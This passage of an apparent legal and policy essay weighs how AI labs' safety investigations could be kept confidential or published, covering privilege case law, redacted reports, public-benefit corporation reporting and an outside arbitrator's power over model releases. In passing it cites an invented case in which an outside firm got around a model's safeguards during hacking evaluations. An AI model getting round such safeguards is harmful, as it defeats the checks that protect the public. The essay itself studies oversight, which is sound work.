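An outside reviewer will need to read a frank report, but a lab's lawyers may not want one written. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential what a company and its lawyers tell each other to get or give legal advice. Work product protection does the same for material such as the interview memos that Oracle's committee withheld. A company that shares protected material with an outsider may lose the protection. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that someone who voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government can't then withhold them from private opponents. A lab that showed its lawyers' report to an attorney general could therefore have to give it to everyone suing the lab.

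Having lawyers direct an investigation doesn't guarantee that the company can keep its report confidential. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm direct an investigation by the security company Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. About fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant had already received it. An investigation that a lab's own safety rules require would be vulnerable to the same argument.

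Companies have responded by writing less down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with people who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to make recommendations, or not to write a report at all, which left clients less able to fix what had gone wrong. The review of Sam Altman's firing reportedly produced no written report either, although nobody has shown that privilege was the reason.

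The fear is reasonable, but it justifies less secrecy than companies often claim. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but doesn't protect the underlying facts. If a model completed 53 tasks, a plaintiff can get the test logs whether or not a lawyer has discussed them. A panel could therefore keep the facts and the legal advice in separate documents from the start. Its investigators would write a factual report that everyone expected outsiders to read, and the lab's lawyers would write a confidential memo about who might sue and for how much. The panel doesn't need the memo to decide whether the release broke a rule.

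At the invented lab, the published version could give the two scores, the threshold, the dates, and the finding that the head of safety had refused to rerun the crashed tests. It would leave out what the hacking tasks were, how the outside firm got around the safeguards, and customers' names. The arbitrator would read everything and could restore any passage that the lab had no good reason to hide. The European Commission similarly removes confidential passages from the competition decisions it publishes.

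Delaware PBCs must report to stockholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted their public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's charter or bylaws can require it to report more often, make the report public and have an outside body certify it. A lab could include its complaint figures and summaries of its rulings in this report. It would be better to put these requirements in the charter, because a board can usually change a bylaw easily.

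Legislators could go further and copy the rule for air accident investigations. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages, although courts do admit its investigators' factual findings. The Board can therefore publish its view of the cause without deciding who pays. Similar protection for a safety panel's conclusions would remove a lab's best excuse for keeping them secret. Victims and stockholders could not use those conclusions as evidence, but they would know what had happened and where to look for proof. The protection should apply only if the panel's report is published, because otherwise a lab could keep a damaging report out of court while telling the public nothing.

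### Should the company keep the last word?

The lab's engineers know its model best and can see problems that an outsider would need weeks to understand. An outsider also loses nothing by stopping a good model. These are the usual reasons judges leave business decisions to boards, and they are fairly strong for a product that changes every few months.

Divided responsibility is a more serious worry. If an arbitrator allowed a model to keep running and the model then caused a disaster, the executives could point out that an independent expert had approved it. They might seek that approval beforehand and stop thinking hard about the risk once they had it.

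Competition also makes labs reluctant to bind themselves. According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's filing, the company will host outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If only one lab accepted an outside veto, it could lose customers to the others. No law requires such a veto, so a lab that found the terms too strict could refuse to have a panel at all.

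However, the company would be judging a risk that falls mostly on other people. A board that wrongly drops a claim for money hurts its own stockholders, who can at least sell their shares or vote, while people harmed by a model can do neither. The differences between states that Krishnan and colleagues found also support outside review, though less conclusively. Knowing that a judge would read the report would very likely affect the people writing it.

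The objections to an outside veto also weaken if the outsider's powers are limited. An arbitrator could enforce the lab's own written rules, order a new investigation when the first was biased or careless, and extend a hold for a few days in the meantime, all without running the company. The arbitrator would not certify models as safe, which takes away most of the executives' excuse. The lab would still decide whether a risk was acceptable when its framework didn't settle the matter. That leaves a gap, because the worst danger may be one that nobody wrote a rule about. A private contract probably can't close it, since few labs would let an outsider overrule them on a question with no agreed answer. A government can close it without the lab's consent, but so far only the European Commission has the power to, and only for models on the European market.
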